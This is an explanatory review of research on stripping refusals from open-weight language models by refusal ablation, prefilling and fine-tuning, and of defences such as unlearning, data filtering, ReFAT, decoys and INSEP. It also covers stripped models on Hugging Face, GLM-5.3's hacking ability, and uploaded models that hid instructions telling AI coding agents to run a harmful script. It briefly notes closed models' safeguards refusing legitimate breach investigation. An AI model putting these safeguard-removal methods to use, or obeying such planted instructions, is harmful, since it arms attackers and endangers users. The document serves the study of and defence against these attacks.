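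Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual words instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. An unfiltered model could have matched their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. To match a model trained with document filtering, it would have needed about one-thirtieth. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering words also harmed biology less than filtering documents did.

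Developers can filter a model's training data and then train the model to refuse requests as a further protection. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned refusals on medical topics better than an unfiltered model did, even though knowing little about a subject might make it harder to recognise which requests to refuse.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further and unlearned during the main training run. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of the discarded documents for a step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary training steps. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need for fine-tuning before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion parameters, the results were:

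| Protection | Medical text needed (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Filtering words | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 |

The last figure is 20 times the first. The advantage grew with model size, but it came with some further damage to the model's performance on biology. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used in the model's main training run, and any attacker could afford to train on that many.

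These results seem to contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood more than a hundred times as much text. The results probably differ because the experiments measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi's small models also knew less medicine to begin with, so it was easier for a filtered model to match an unfiltered one. Both experiments suggest that the effects of the main training run last longer than those of a later edit, but they differ on how much protection this gives.

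Filtering also has practical limits. A developer has to decide what to leave out before training begins, and filtering doesn't help with models that are already public.

### Are refusals easier to remove than knowledge?

Attackers have cheaply removed nearly all refusals from many models, with little loss of ability. Developers who tried to remove knowledge have mostly hidden it instead, and other researchers have recovered it with a handful of examples. Only the most recent methods may be exceptions.

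But these results don't compare refusals and knowledge on equal terms, because only the developer's edit has to withstand attempts to reverse it. An attacker cares only about how the model behaves now. By that standard, most unlearning methods would look excellent, since they lower test scores on the removed knowledge to chance and leave the model usable.

A fair test would judge the removal of refusals by the same standard as developers' removal of knowledge. Researchers could strip a model's refusals, retrain it to refuse requests on a few topics, and check whether refusals on other topics return, as Deeb and Roger did with facts. None of the experiments described here did this. The refusals would probably return easily, because fine-tuned models that have stopped refusing can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. If so, attackers, like developers, hide what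 they try to remove more than they delete it.

Łucki and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a fair comparison of refusal training and unlearning, because it used both to protect the same knowledge in the same model. Refusal training held up better than RMU against all four attacks in the table, but worse than negative preference optimization, so neither kind of protection was clearly more durable.

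The asymmetry therefore seems to depend less on the difference between refusals and knowledge than on who edits the model last. Small edits made after the main training run are usually easy to reverse, and an attacker with an open-weight model can always make the last edit. Deeb and Roger's argument for removing information outright, instead of making it harder to reach, is strongest here, because an attacker cannot uncover information that the model no longer contains.

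Xiao and colleagues warn that more persistent unlearning could remove safety behaviour as well as hazardous knowledge. An attacker gains little from that persistence, however, because removing refusals temporarily is already enough.

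## Experiments on protecting refusals from removal

Developers can prepare a model for refusal ablation before releasing it. Researchers have tried training the model to refuse even when its refusal direction is removed, spreading refusal more widely, disguising the signal that attackers measure, and making harmful and harmless requests hard to separate. Several of these defences keep most refusals in place after a basic ablation, but they do much worse against attackers who adapt to the defence or fine-tune the model.

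### Training refusals to survive deletion

The most direct defence is to delete the refusal direction during safety training and train the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, proposed this mainly as a defence against deceptive prompts. They found that four kinds of deceptive prompt all weakened the refusal signal in a model's activations, and that restoring the signal made the prompts largely ineffective. Deleting the direction could therefore imitate many attacks at once with little computation. Their method, ReFAT, recalculates the direction as training proceeds.

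In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) delete the refusal direction during training at randomly chosen layers and points in the text, so that the model cannot depend on any one place. They calculate the direction once, before training, because recalculating it gave unstable results. They report that their method cut the success of six kinds of attack by about 95% across four model families.

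*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents a third version, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which repeatedly searches for the deletion that currently does the most damage and trains the model against it. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, ART reduced the share of harmful requests for which refusal ablation succeeded from 93% to 49%. It also raised refusals of harmless instructions from 0% to 11%.

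Brugere and colleagues see a weakness in all three methods, which leave the activations on harmful and harmless requests far apart. An attacker can therefore measure the finished model again and find another usable direction.

### Spreading refusal more widely

Ordinary refusals are short and similar, which might be why a single direction controls them. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models on longer refusals that describe the topic neutrally, decline the request, and then explain the ethical reason.

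| Model | Refusals after ablation, original model | Refusals after ablation, long-refusal model | General knowledge of the long-refusal model, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7 | 92.7 | 46.4, 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1 | 90.9 | 65.0, 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6 | 96.7 | 59.6, 54.4 |

Two of the long-refusal models lost about five points of general knowledge when the researchers deleted the direction, several times as much as the original models lost. This fits the idea that refusal had become mixed with other abilities, so an attacker couldn't remove it without damaging the model. But the long-refusal models had also been trained on more than 4,000 additional refusals. Without a comparison model trained on as many short refusals, it isn't clear how much of the protection came from their length.

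A developer could spread safety more widely still by building it into the main training run. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on different data. One version used only text that a classifier had rated safe, plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational material. Others added conversations containing refusals, labels marking harmful text, or both.

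The researchers gave each version 50 harmful requests before and after ablation. The version with only filtered and rewritten text refused the most requests at first but stopped refusing many of them after ablation. The version with every ingredient changed the least and still refused most of the requests.

However, the attack in this experiment was probably weak. It removed no refusals from a Qwen3 model, although Brugere and colleagues found undefended Qwen3 14B highly vulnerable to basic ablation. A likely reason is that Agnihotri and colleagues, according to their description, subtracted each group's average from its activations before calculating the direction. This removes the difference that ordinary refusal ablation targets. The study therefore gives little evidence that safety content in the main training run would survive the standard attack.

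### Disguising the signal

Other defences leave refusal behaviour unchanged and try to mislead the attacker's measurement of the refusal signal. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) presents AMRA, which edits the layers that produce this signal so that they produce small random vectors instead. The method then adjusts later layers to respond to these vectors as they did to the original signal.

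Truong measured refusal with a score that rises as a model refuses more strongly. In Gemma 2 9B, ablation lowered the score from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it, so the attack still partly worked. The defence also cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%. In Llama 3 8B, the defence lowered mathematics accuracy by only 1.4 points, but it also gave less protection, raising the score after ablation from 5.7 to 7.8.

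*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) uses a decoy to mislead attackers without hiding the real refusal signal. It alters a few units that contribute little to the model's output so that they add a large signal in directions unrelated to refusal when a request looks harmful. The difference between the attacker's two averages then points mostly towards the decoy, so deleting that direction leaves refusal working.

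In Llama 3 8B, the decoy reduced the success rate of basic ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. Decoys in random directions reduced it only to 72.3%, so the choice of direction matters. Calculating a decoy took about two minutes on one graphics processor, compared with at least an hour for the defences that retrain the model.

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a defense that corrupts the refusal signal at the layer where attackers measure it and restores it at the next layer. The researchers tested the defense with an automated search for edits that remove refusals while changing the model little. The defense raised the lowest refusal rate the search could reach from 16.25% to 71.75%, averaged over four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models.

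An attacker who suspects a decoy can delete it, measure again and delete whatever direction appears next. Muhamed and colleagues tested up to eight rounds of this on Llama 3 8B. The attack's best success rate was 65% against a version of their own defence designed for repeated attacks. It was 60% against ReFAT, 58% against another defence that retrains the model, and 75% against representation rerouting. Basic ablation had succeeded less than 5% of the time against each of these last three defences. Preparing the decoy for attacks that delete several directions made it weaker against basic ablation, which deletes only one.

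Truong points out that disguising the signal is useless if attackers can get the unprotected weights, because they can remove the refusals from those instead. A developer therefore has to add such a defence before the first release.

### Making harmful and harmless requests hard to separate

INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan presented in 2026, aims to remove the difference that attackers measure. It begins with the position of each activation h along the refusal direction r, which is the dot product p = h·r. It then calculates how well these positions separate the two kinds of request:

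separability = (average p for harmful requests − average p for harmless requests)² / (variance of p for harmful requests + variance of p for harmless requests)

The variance measures how widely the values in a group are spread. Suppose harmful requests average 5, harmless ones average 1, and both groups have a variance of 1. The separability is 4² / 2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 3.1 and 2.9 without changing the variances, the separability falls to 0.2² / 2 = 0.02. Shrinking all the activations by the same factor doesn't lower the separability, because halving every value, for example, divides both the top and bottom of the fraction by four.

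At each training step, INSEP picks out the harmful and harmless requests that are easiest to separate and adjusts the model to bring them closer together. It also recalculates the refusal direction, as an attacker would. Other parts of the training objective train the model to keep refusing the harmful requests it refused before and keep answering the harmless ones it answered. They also train it to refuse harmful requests when someone else has written an agreeable opening to its reply, a trick known as *prefilling*.

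INSEP takes the aim of equal averages from concept erasure but, unlike LEACE, applies it only along the refusal direction. The model can therefore still refuse using other information in its activations, which the attacker's projection doesn't delete.

Measurements on Llama 3.2 1B support this account. Before training, a randomly chosen harmful request lay further along the refusal direction than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about chance level. However, a different direction still separated the two groups with a score of 99.9%, so INSEP had not erased the concept in LEACE's sense.

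An attacker might instead delete the direction that best distinguishes harmful requests. Brugere and colleagues tested this and used a classifier to score the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. The defended model scored 0.036, almost the same as the 0.032 it scored after ordinary ablation. The undefended model scored 0.395, compared with 0.540 after ordinary ablation, so this direction is evidently not the one that best controls refusal.

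### How a broken model can look safe

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. ReFAT, ART and AMRA were designed to protect refusals from ablation or related attacks. The others were representation rerouting, latent adversarial training (which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations) and Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning. The researchers attacked every defended model with prefilling and with four methods that edit the weights to remove refusals. They repeated each defence's training three times, and most of the attacks as well, to see how much the results varied.

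A low harm score can be misleading because the classifier also gives low scores to gibberish, evasions and replies about something else. A model that refuses everything also gets a low score. Latent adversarial training gave Llama 3.2 1B an average harm score of 0.003, but the model refused more than 85% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. With AMRA, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.007, but only 17% of its replies addressed the question.

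The researchers therefore combined harm with measures of quality:

composite = (1 − average harm) × lowest behaviour score × share of general knowledge kept

The behaviour scores are the share of replies that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless requests the model doesn't refuse. The composite uses the lowest of the three, so a model can't offset incoherent replies by rarely refusing harmless requests. With AMRA, for example, Qwen2.5 7B had an average harm score of 0.063, slightly better than the 0.075 it had with INSEP. But only 52.7% of its replies addressed the question, and it kept about 85% of its general knowledge. Its composite was therefore 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.85, or about 0.42, which is worse than its score with no defence.

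The table gives the main results. All columns except the last are for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Defence | Harm after basic ablation | Harm after an automated tool | Replies that address the question | Composite | Mean composite, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.171 | 0.995 | 0.864 | 0.799 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.598 | 0.966 | 0.607 | 0.556 |
| Booster | 0.432 | 0.770 | 0.984 | 0.551 | 0.474 |
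| Latent adversarial training | 0.608 | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| None | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.987 | 0.471 | 0.469 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.797 | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.459 | 0.563 |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.527 | 0.416 | 0.378 (seven models) |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.847 | 0.988 | 0.291 | 0.391 |

INSEP had the highest composite score on all eight models, while every rival scored below the undefended model on at least one. INSEP's lead was smallest on Mistral 7B, where its average harm was still about 0.29 and ART was close behind. On Phi-4, INSEP raised refusals of harmless requests from about 10% to 22%. INSEP was trained against prefilling, which gave it an advantage on one of the five attacks, but leaving out that attack hardly changed its mean composite score (0.789 without it).

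Reducing separability accounts for only part of this success. When the researchers retrained Qwen2.5 7B using only the parts of INSEP that preserve behaviour, harm after basic ablation was 0.430, roughly halfway between the undefended model's 0.801 and full INSEP's 0.052. In another variant, they stopped training the model to keep answering harmless requests. Average harm fell from 0.056 to 0.031, but the composite worsened from 0.878 to 0.486.

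The competing defences' low scores are less certain than INSEP's high ones. In the experiments by Muhamed and colleagues, basic ablation succeeded only 4.4% of the time against a publicly available Llama 3 8B protected with ReFAT, but in the INSEP benchmark, ReFAT made models more vulnerable on average than no defence. Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild ReFAT, ART and AMRA from their published descriptions, and these versions may not work as well as the originals. However, they also made 100 attempts to find better settings for each of four competing defences on Qwen2.5 7B. The best composite score was 0.763, below INSEP's 0.864 with its default settings.

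### Adaptive attacks and fine-tuning

The attackers in the INSEP benchmark measured the refusal direction again on each defended model but otherwise adapted little to the defence. In one further test on Llama 3.2 1B, they searched more places in the model for a usable direction, and the worst harm score reached 0.328. Extending INSEP's training to those places reduced it to 0.133. The researchers did not test attackers who train a new direction on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with undefended models. They also did not test attackers who repeatedly measure and delete refusal directions, which succeeded more than half the time against every defence on which Muhamed and colleagues tried it. INSEP might resist this attack better because it leaves less difference to measure, but nobody has shown that it does.

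The main benchmark also left out harmful fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues tested it only on Llama 3.2 1B, where a short fine-tuning attack produced harm scores of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. None of the other six defences helped noticeably, and four of the seven defended models ended up slightly more harmful than the undefended one. The researchers regard fine-tuning as a separate threat, which is reasonable for studying a mechanism, but an attacker who has the weights can choose either method.

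Defences against fine-tuning have the opposite gap. Kuo and colleagues tested several on Llama 3.1 8B, including SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's other abilities, and tamper attack resistance, which Che and colleagues had found very damaging when they used it to protect unlearning. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

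| Protection | Harmful fine-tuning | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| Tamper attack resistance with ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART helped against ablation but not against fine-tuning. Combining it with tamper attack resistance gave some protection against both, but each attack still succeeded on a large share of requests.

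The results for the tamper attack resistance defence depend heavily on the set-up. In another of the paper's experiments on the same model, ablation succeeded against it on 26% of requests, even though the attacker could try 96 variants of the edit on each request. With a single variant chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Part of this resistance may reflect damage to the model, because the defence had lowered its general knowledge score from 68.0% to 47.4% before any attack. SEAM did much less damage, and a single variant chosen in advance succeeded against it on 58% of requests.

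Kuo and colleagues conclude, much as Deeb and Roger do, that robust safety for open-weight models will require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

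## What has happened to models released with open weights

People who strip refusals from open-weight models often publish the results on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Their uploads give a rough idea of how common removal has become. Governments and companies have also tested how much recent models could help an attacker. There is much less evidence of what attackers have done with these models.

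### Stripped models on public platforms

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the name of a removal tool), according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). That is roughly one in 500 models on the site, based on a November scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories described in ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

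The count relies on tags that uploaders choose themselves, so it misses untagged stripped models and all private copies. It may also include the same edited model several times, because people often upload it compressed to different sizes. A tiny stripped model counts as much as a stripped version of the most capable open-weight model. The figure is good evidence that removal has become routine, but it doesn't show how many people use the stripped models or why.

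Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model stripped of its safety training does not necessarily break this rule, since its maker may have had another purpose. In early October, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with strong hacking skills. The version's name advertised it for offensive cyber operations.

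Stokel-Walker found similar models still available in November. The makers of one, also based on GLM-5.3, said it was built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. The developer of the deleted model still offered another stripped version of GLM-5.3 to anyone who accepted certain conditions. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. A rule based on purpose is also easy to evade, because an uploader can change the description without changing the model.

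Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that distributing stripped models freely to everyone is a separate problem from determined criminals being able to strip a model themselves. People who use ready-made copies don't need the expertise to edit a model or have to pay for the edit.

In September 2026, a start-up began charging $20 a month for access to models with their refusals removed, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026). Mills mentions security testing and the production of training data as uses. A hosted service lets customers use the largest open-weight models, which run only on data-centre machines, without having their own hardware. But the provider could monitor requests and close accounts, so a careful criminal has reason to prefer a private copy.

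### GLM-5.2 and the limits of its refusals

Removing a model's safety training makes little difference if the model already rarely refuses requests. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, reported that the model refused no harmful requests.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers gave the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. The testers also gave it ten tasks, of up to 300 turns each, that involved building an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. The model never refused during these tasks.

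The difference is probably that the exploit tasks did not state a malicious purpose. Someone who wants GLM-5.2 to build an exploit therefore gains almost nothing by stripping its refusals, as long as they don't state a criminal purpose.

Stripped versions could make more of a difference in biology, where GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions. It answered such questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, though much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. It tested no stripped versions, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

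In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise reports that refusals barely hindered its tests. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally declined a task, but the testers got past this with little effort.

Weak refusals can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked the work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Investigators and attackers may need to analyse the same malicious code, so a model trained to refuse such work will refuse both.

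### GLM-5.3 with and without its refusals

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, having trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from post-training. Much of its hacking skill therefore came from post-training, as its refusals did, whereas most knowledge of hazardous biology comes from the main training run.

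Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that it also planned to restrict the most sensitive functions to verified users. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified downloaded copies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai eventually released all 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter and redistribute them.

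Researchers at Anthropic, an American developer of closed-weight models, then tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the detailed results.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
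|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control of other open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

The two models' scores were too close on either test to separate them reliably. GLM-5.2 scored zero on the second test, and Anthropic interprets this as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. Four successes are weak evidence for that, but a practical trial supports it. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

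An expert chose the target and supervised the work, so the trial shows what a skilled user might achieve with little effort, not how well a beginner would do.

Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's refusals in a simulated attack, with 50 attempts for each technique. Two techniques that left the weights unchanged made the model comply in 64% and 92% of attempts. Refusal ablation made it comply in all 50, four more than the better of those two techniques.

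Ablation had a much larger effect on a broader set of clearly harmful requests. The original model refused more than 90% of them, while the edited versions refused 2% to 12% and were just as accurate on science questions. Science accuracy is only indirect evidence about hacking skill, but in earlier experiments, careful edits also left most abilities intact. A developer on Hugging Face claims a refusal rate of 7.5% for a stripped version of GLM-5.3, which is within the range Anthropic measured, although the test requests were probably different.

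Editing GLM-5.3 took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of GPU time, worth roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Both figures are far above the $5 that Arditi and colleagues estimated in 2024 for a 70-billion-parameter model. GLM-5.3 is more than four times as large, which accounts for some of the difference, and much of the rest probably comes from searching for an edit that worked. Many criminal groups could afford even $4,400. Other people had put modified versions of the model online within days of its release.

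Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. That is fair when users are willing to edit the weights or try a simple trick, but it understates how often the model refused people who openly asked for something harmful. The researchers also report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Vonk points out that customers of a closed model cannot use two of the three techniques, so this result mainly shows the value of keeping the weights private. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor.

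### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once in simulations by the security company Irregular, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. CAISI considered it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far, but estimated that it was about four months behind the best American models.

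CAISI's estimate may seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview. Both organisations used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Z.ai also published its own score on it.

| Tester | What counts towards the score | GLM-5.3 | Closed model used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits, as a share of all attempts | 12.2% | 13.7% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
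| Z.ai | Probably includes partial progress | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | Partial progress, best of three attempts | 61.1% | 100% (best American result) |

Anthropic and CAISI disagree mostly because they chose different comparisons for GLM-5.3. Anthropic used a model it had announced in April, while CAISI used the best American result available by September. An open-weight model can match the leading closed model at one point and still be well behind its successor. The scoring also matters, because partial progress is of little use to someone who needs a working exploit, but a skilled hacker might be able to finish the work.

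AISI has measured more systematically how long it takes open-weight models to match the abilities of closed models. It used 70 short tasks testing particular skills, and longer simulated attacks on computer networks. One attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
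| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This range slightly understates the delay for DeepSeek, which did worse in the 32-step attack than a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it used only a few. No one was defending the simulated networks, so a model that succeeded there might not be able to break into a well-protected company.

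AISI warned that these figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests, and its weights were public less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The delay before open-weight models catch up gives defenders time to prepare. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But those vulnerabilities still have to be fixed, and many users are slow to install updates. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, attackers can strip its refusals within days, which adds almost nothing to the delay.

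AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make many attempts with a weaker model for the price of one with a stronger model, although repetition won't help with a step the weaker model cannot do at all.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and what stripping would still expose

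Moonshot, another Chinese company, tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing cyberattack material from its training. The Next Web reported that month, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points over its predecessor. It still gained 48, about five sixths as much, but the share of the test it failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

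Someone who strips the refusals from Kimi K3.1 Pro should therefore still get a very capable hacking model. If the lower score reflects missing skill, the stripped model would keep its 81% but could not regain the 9.5 points it lost. If Moonshot's changes also made the model refuse some of the test, stripping might recover part of that loss. Running the same test on a stripped copy would show how much of the drop came from refusals. Stokel-Walker found a version advertised as unrestricted on Hugging Face by November.

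General programming skill probably explains why the score fell so little. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find errors and write programs already has much of what it needs to build an exploit, and Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to keep those abilities. Filtering probably worked better for O'Brien and colleagues because hazardous biology consists largely of specialised facts, which a developer can leave out without making the model worse at ordinary tasks.

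Moonshot may also have removed more than a single test shows. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test that uses known vulnerabilities, but it took full control of a program in only 4% of Anthropic's harder tasks. A 9.5-point drop on one hacking test could come with a larger loss on harder tasks, or with almost none.

An attacker might also try supplying the missing material in the prompt, which worked on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Descriptions of attack techniques are widely available. It is unclear how much work this would take for a model that already scores 81%.

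Despite the omission, Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on a general index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). A developer can evidently remove attack material and still produce a leading open-weight model, though this model kept most of its hacking skill.

### Evidence of attacks

The test results suggest that serious attacks with stripped models are possible. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, observed in October 2026 that little public evidence of such attacks had appeared. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for two months or less, and investigators often take longer than that to discover and explain a break-in.

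One possible case came shortly before GLM-5.3's release. Researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Axios does not say which models the agents used or whether anyone had removed the models' safety training. An agent is a program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model. The case shows that attackers use freely available AI tools, but it isn't evidence that removing refusals made a difference.

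Misuse of closed models is easier to detect than misuse of open-weight models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites Anthropic's reports on hackers and spies who had AI agents do much of their work. Anthropic could write those reports because the attackers were using its service. No developer sees the requests that someone sends to a private copy of GLM-5.3. Investigators would have to infer that a model was used from traces on the victim's computers, and an exploit written by a model may look much like one written by a person.

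Saxe expects private models to change cybercrime by helping with many stages of it at once, including breaking into a network, staying inside it and spreading to other machines. If that happens, the first sign might be an increase in familiar crimes, with nothing to show which of them involved a stripped model. The lack of public evidence is therefore only weak evidence that criminals aren't using these models, though it is stronger evidence that the models haven't yet caused a major disaster, which would be harder to miss.

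The clearest documented harm so far has been to people looking for models stripped of safety training. In November 2026, the security researchers malspark found five models on Hugging Face, all advertised as uncensored, that contained hidden attacks. Two included a program that gives an intruder remote control of a Windows computer. The other three contained instructions meant to make AI coding agents download and run a harmful script.

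People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November, according to ThreatRoundup. The number of infected computers may be much smaller. The two models with the remote-control program accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and copies of them downloaded before 26 November lacked the part that starts the program. Some people may also have downloaded a model more than once or never run it.

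Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file still available that day on Ollama, another platform for sharing models. The copy's page showed 173 downloads. Disabling the originals also did not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

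## Whether better removal methods help defenders more than attackers

Stripped models are common, but there is little public evidence that they have been used in attacks. Researchers who improve removal methods therefore have to rely largely on argument to judge whether their work does more good than harm, and they disagree. Some hope to delete hazardous knowledge so thoroughly that a model without refusals would have none left to provide. Others worry about who else will use the methods, or think that one more publication changes little. Some people also want models without refusals for ordinary reasons.

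### Leaving nothing to unlock

Fabien Roger, who devised the retraining test with Deeb, argues that if a model could help someone build a biological weapon because it has memorised certain facts, deleting those facts would end that danger even if the model stopped refusing dangerous requests. Roger considers existing unlearning methods much closer to refusal training than to deletion, but thinks deletion is possible. One idea is to train the model on documents full of plausible falsehoods about the hazardous subject, so that it can no longer distinguish true claims from false ones. The simplest version failed the retraining test.

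A reliable method would also let a developer train one model and produce variants with different knowledge. Virologists, for example, might get a version that is unavailable to the public.

Siddiqui and colleagues reach a similar position with a different argument. Safety training teaches a model to judge requests by their context, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Siddiqui and colleagues want some limits to hold in every context, so that no one could get detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, for example. For open-weight models, they consider control over the training data the most robust defence.

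Critics of unlearning reply that dangerous abilities are rarely separable from useful ones, and that reasoning makes the problem harder. Suppose a model knows facts A and B, which together imply a hazardous fact C. Deleting C achieves little if the model can work it out again. The developer then has three options:

- Delete A or B as well, which harmless users may need.
- Weaken the model's reasoning in general, which would make it nearly useless.
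- Teach the model to avoid this one inference and no others. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, so such a narrow exception would probably be shallow and easy to undo.

The objection becomes stronger as models get better at reasoning. It applies less to isolated facts, such as a person's address, which nobody can deduce from general knowledge.

Siddiqui and colleagues accept much of this, and list dual use and the recombination of harmless facts as open problems. But they argue that removal doesn't have to be perfect, because making knowledge harder to recover would stop most realistic attackers, even if it couldn't stop someone with unlimited resources, the model's weights and its training data.

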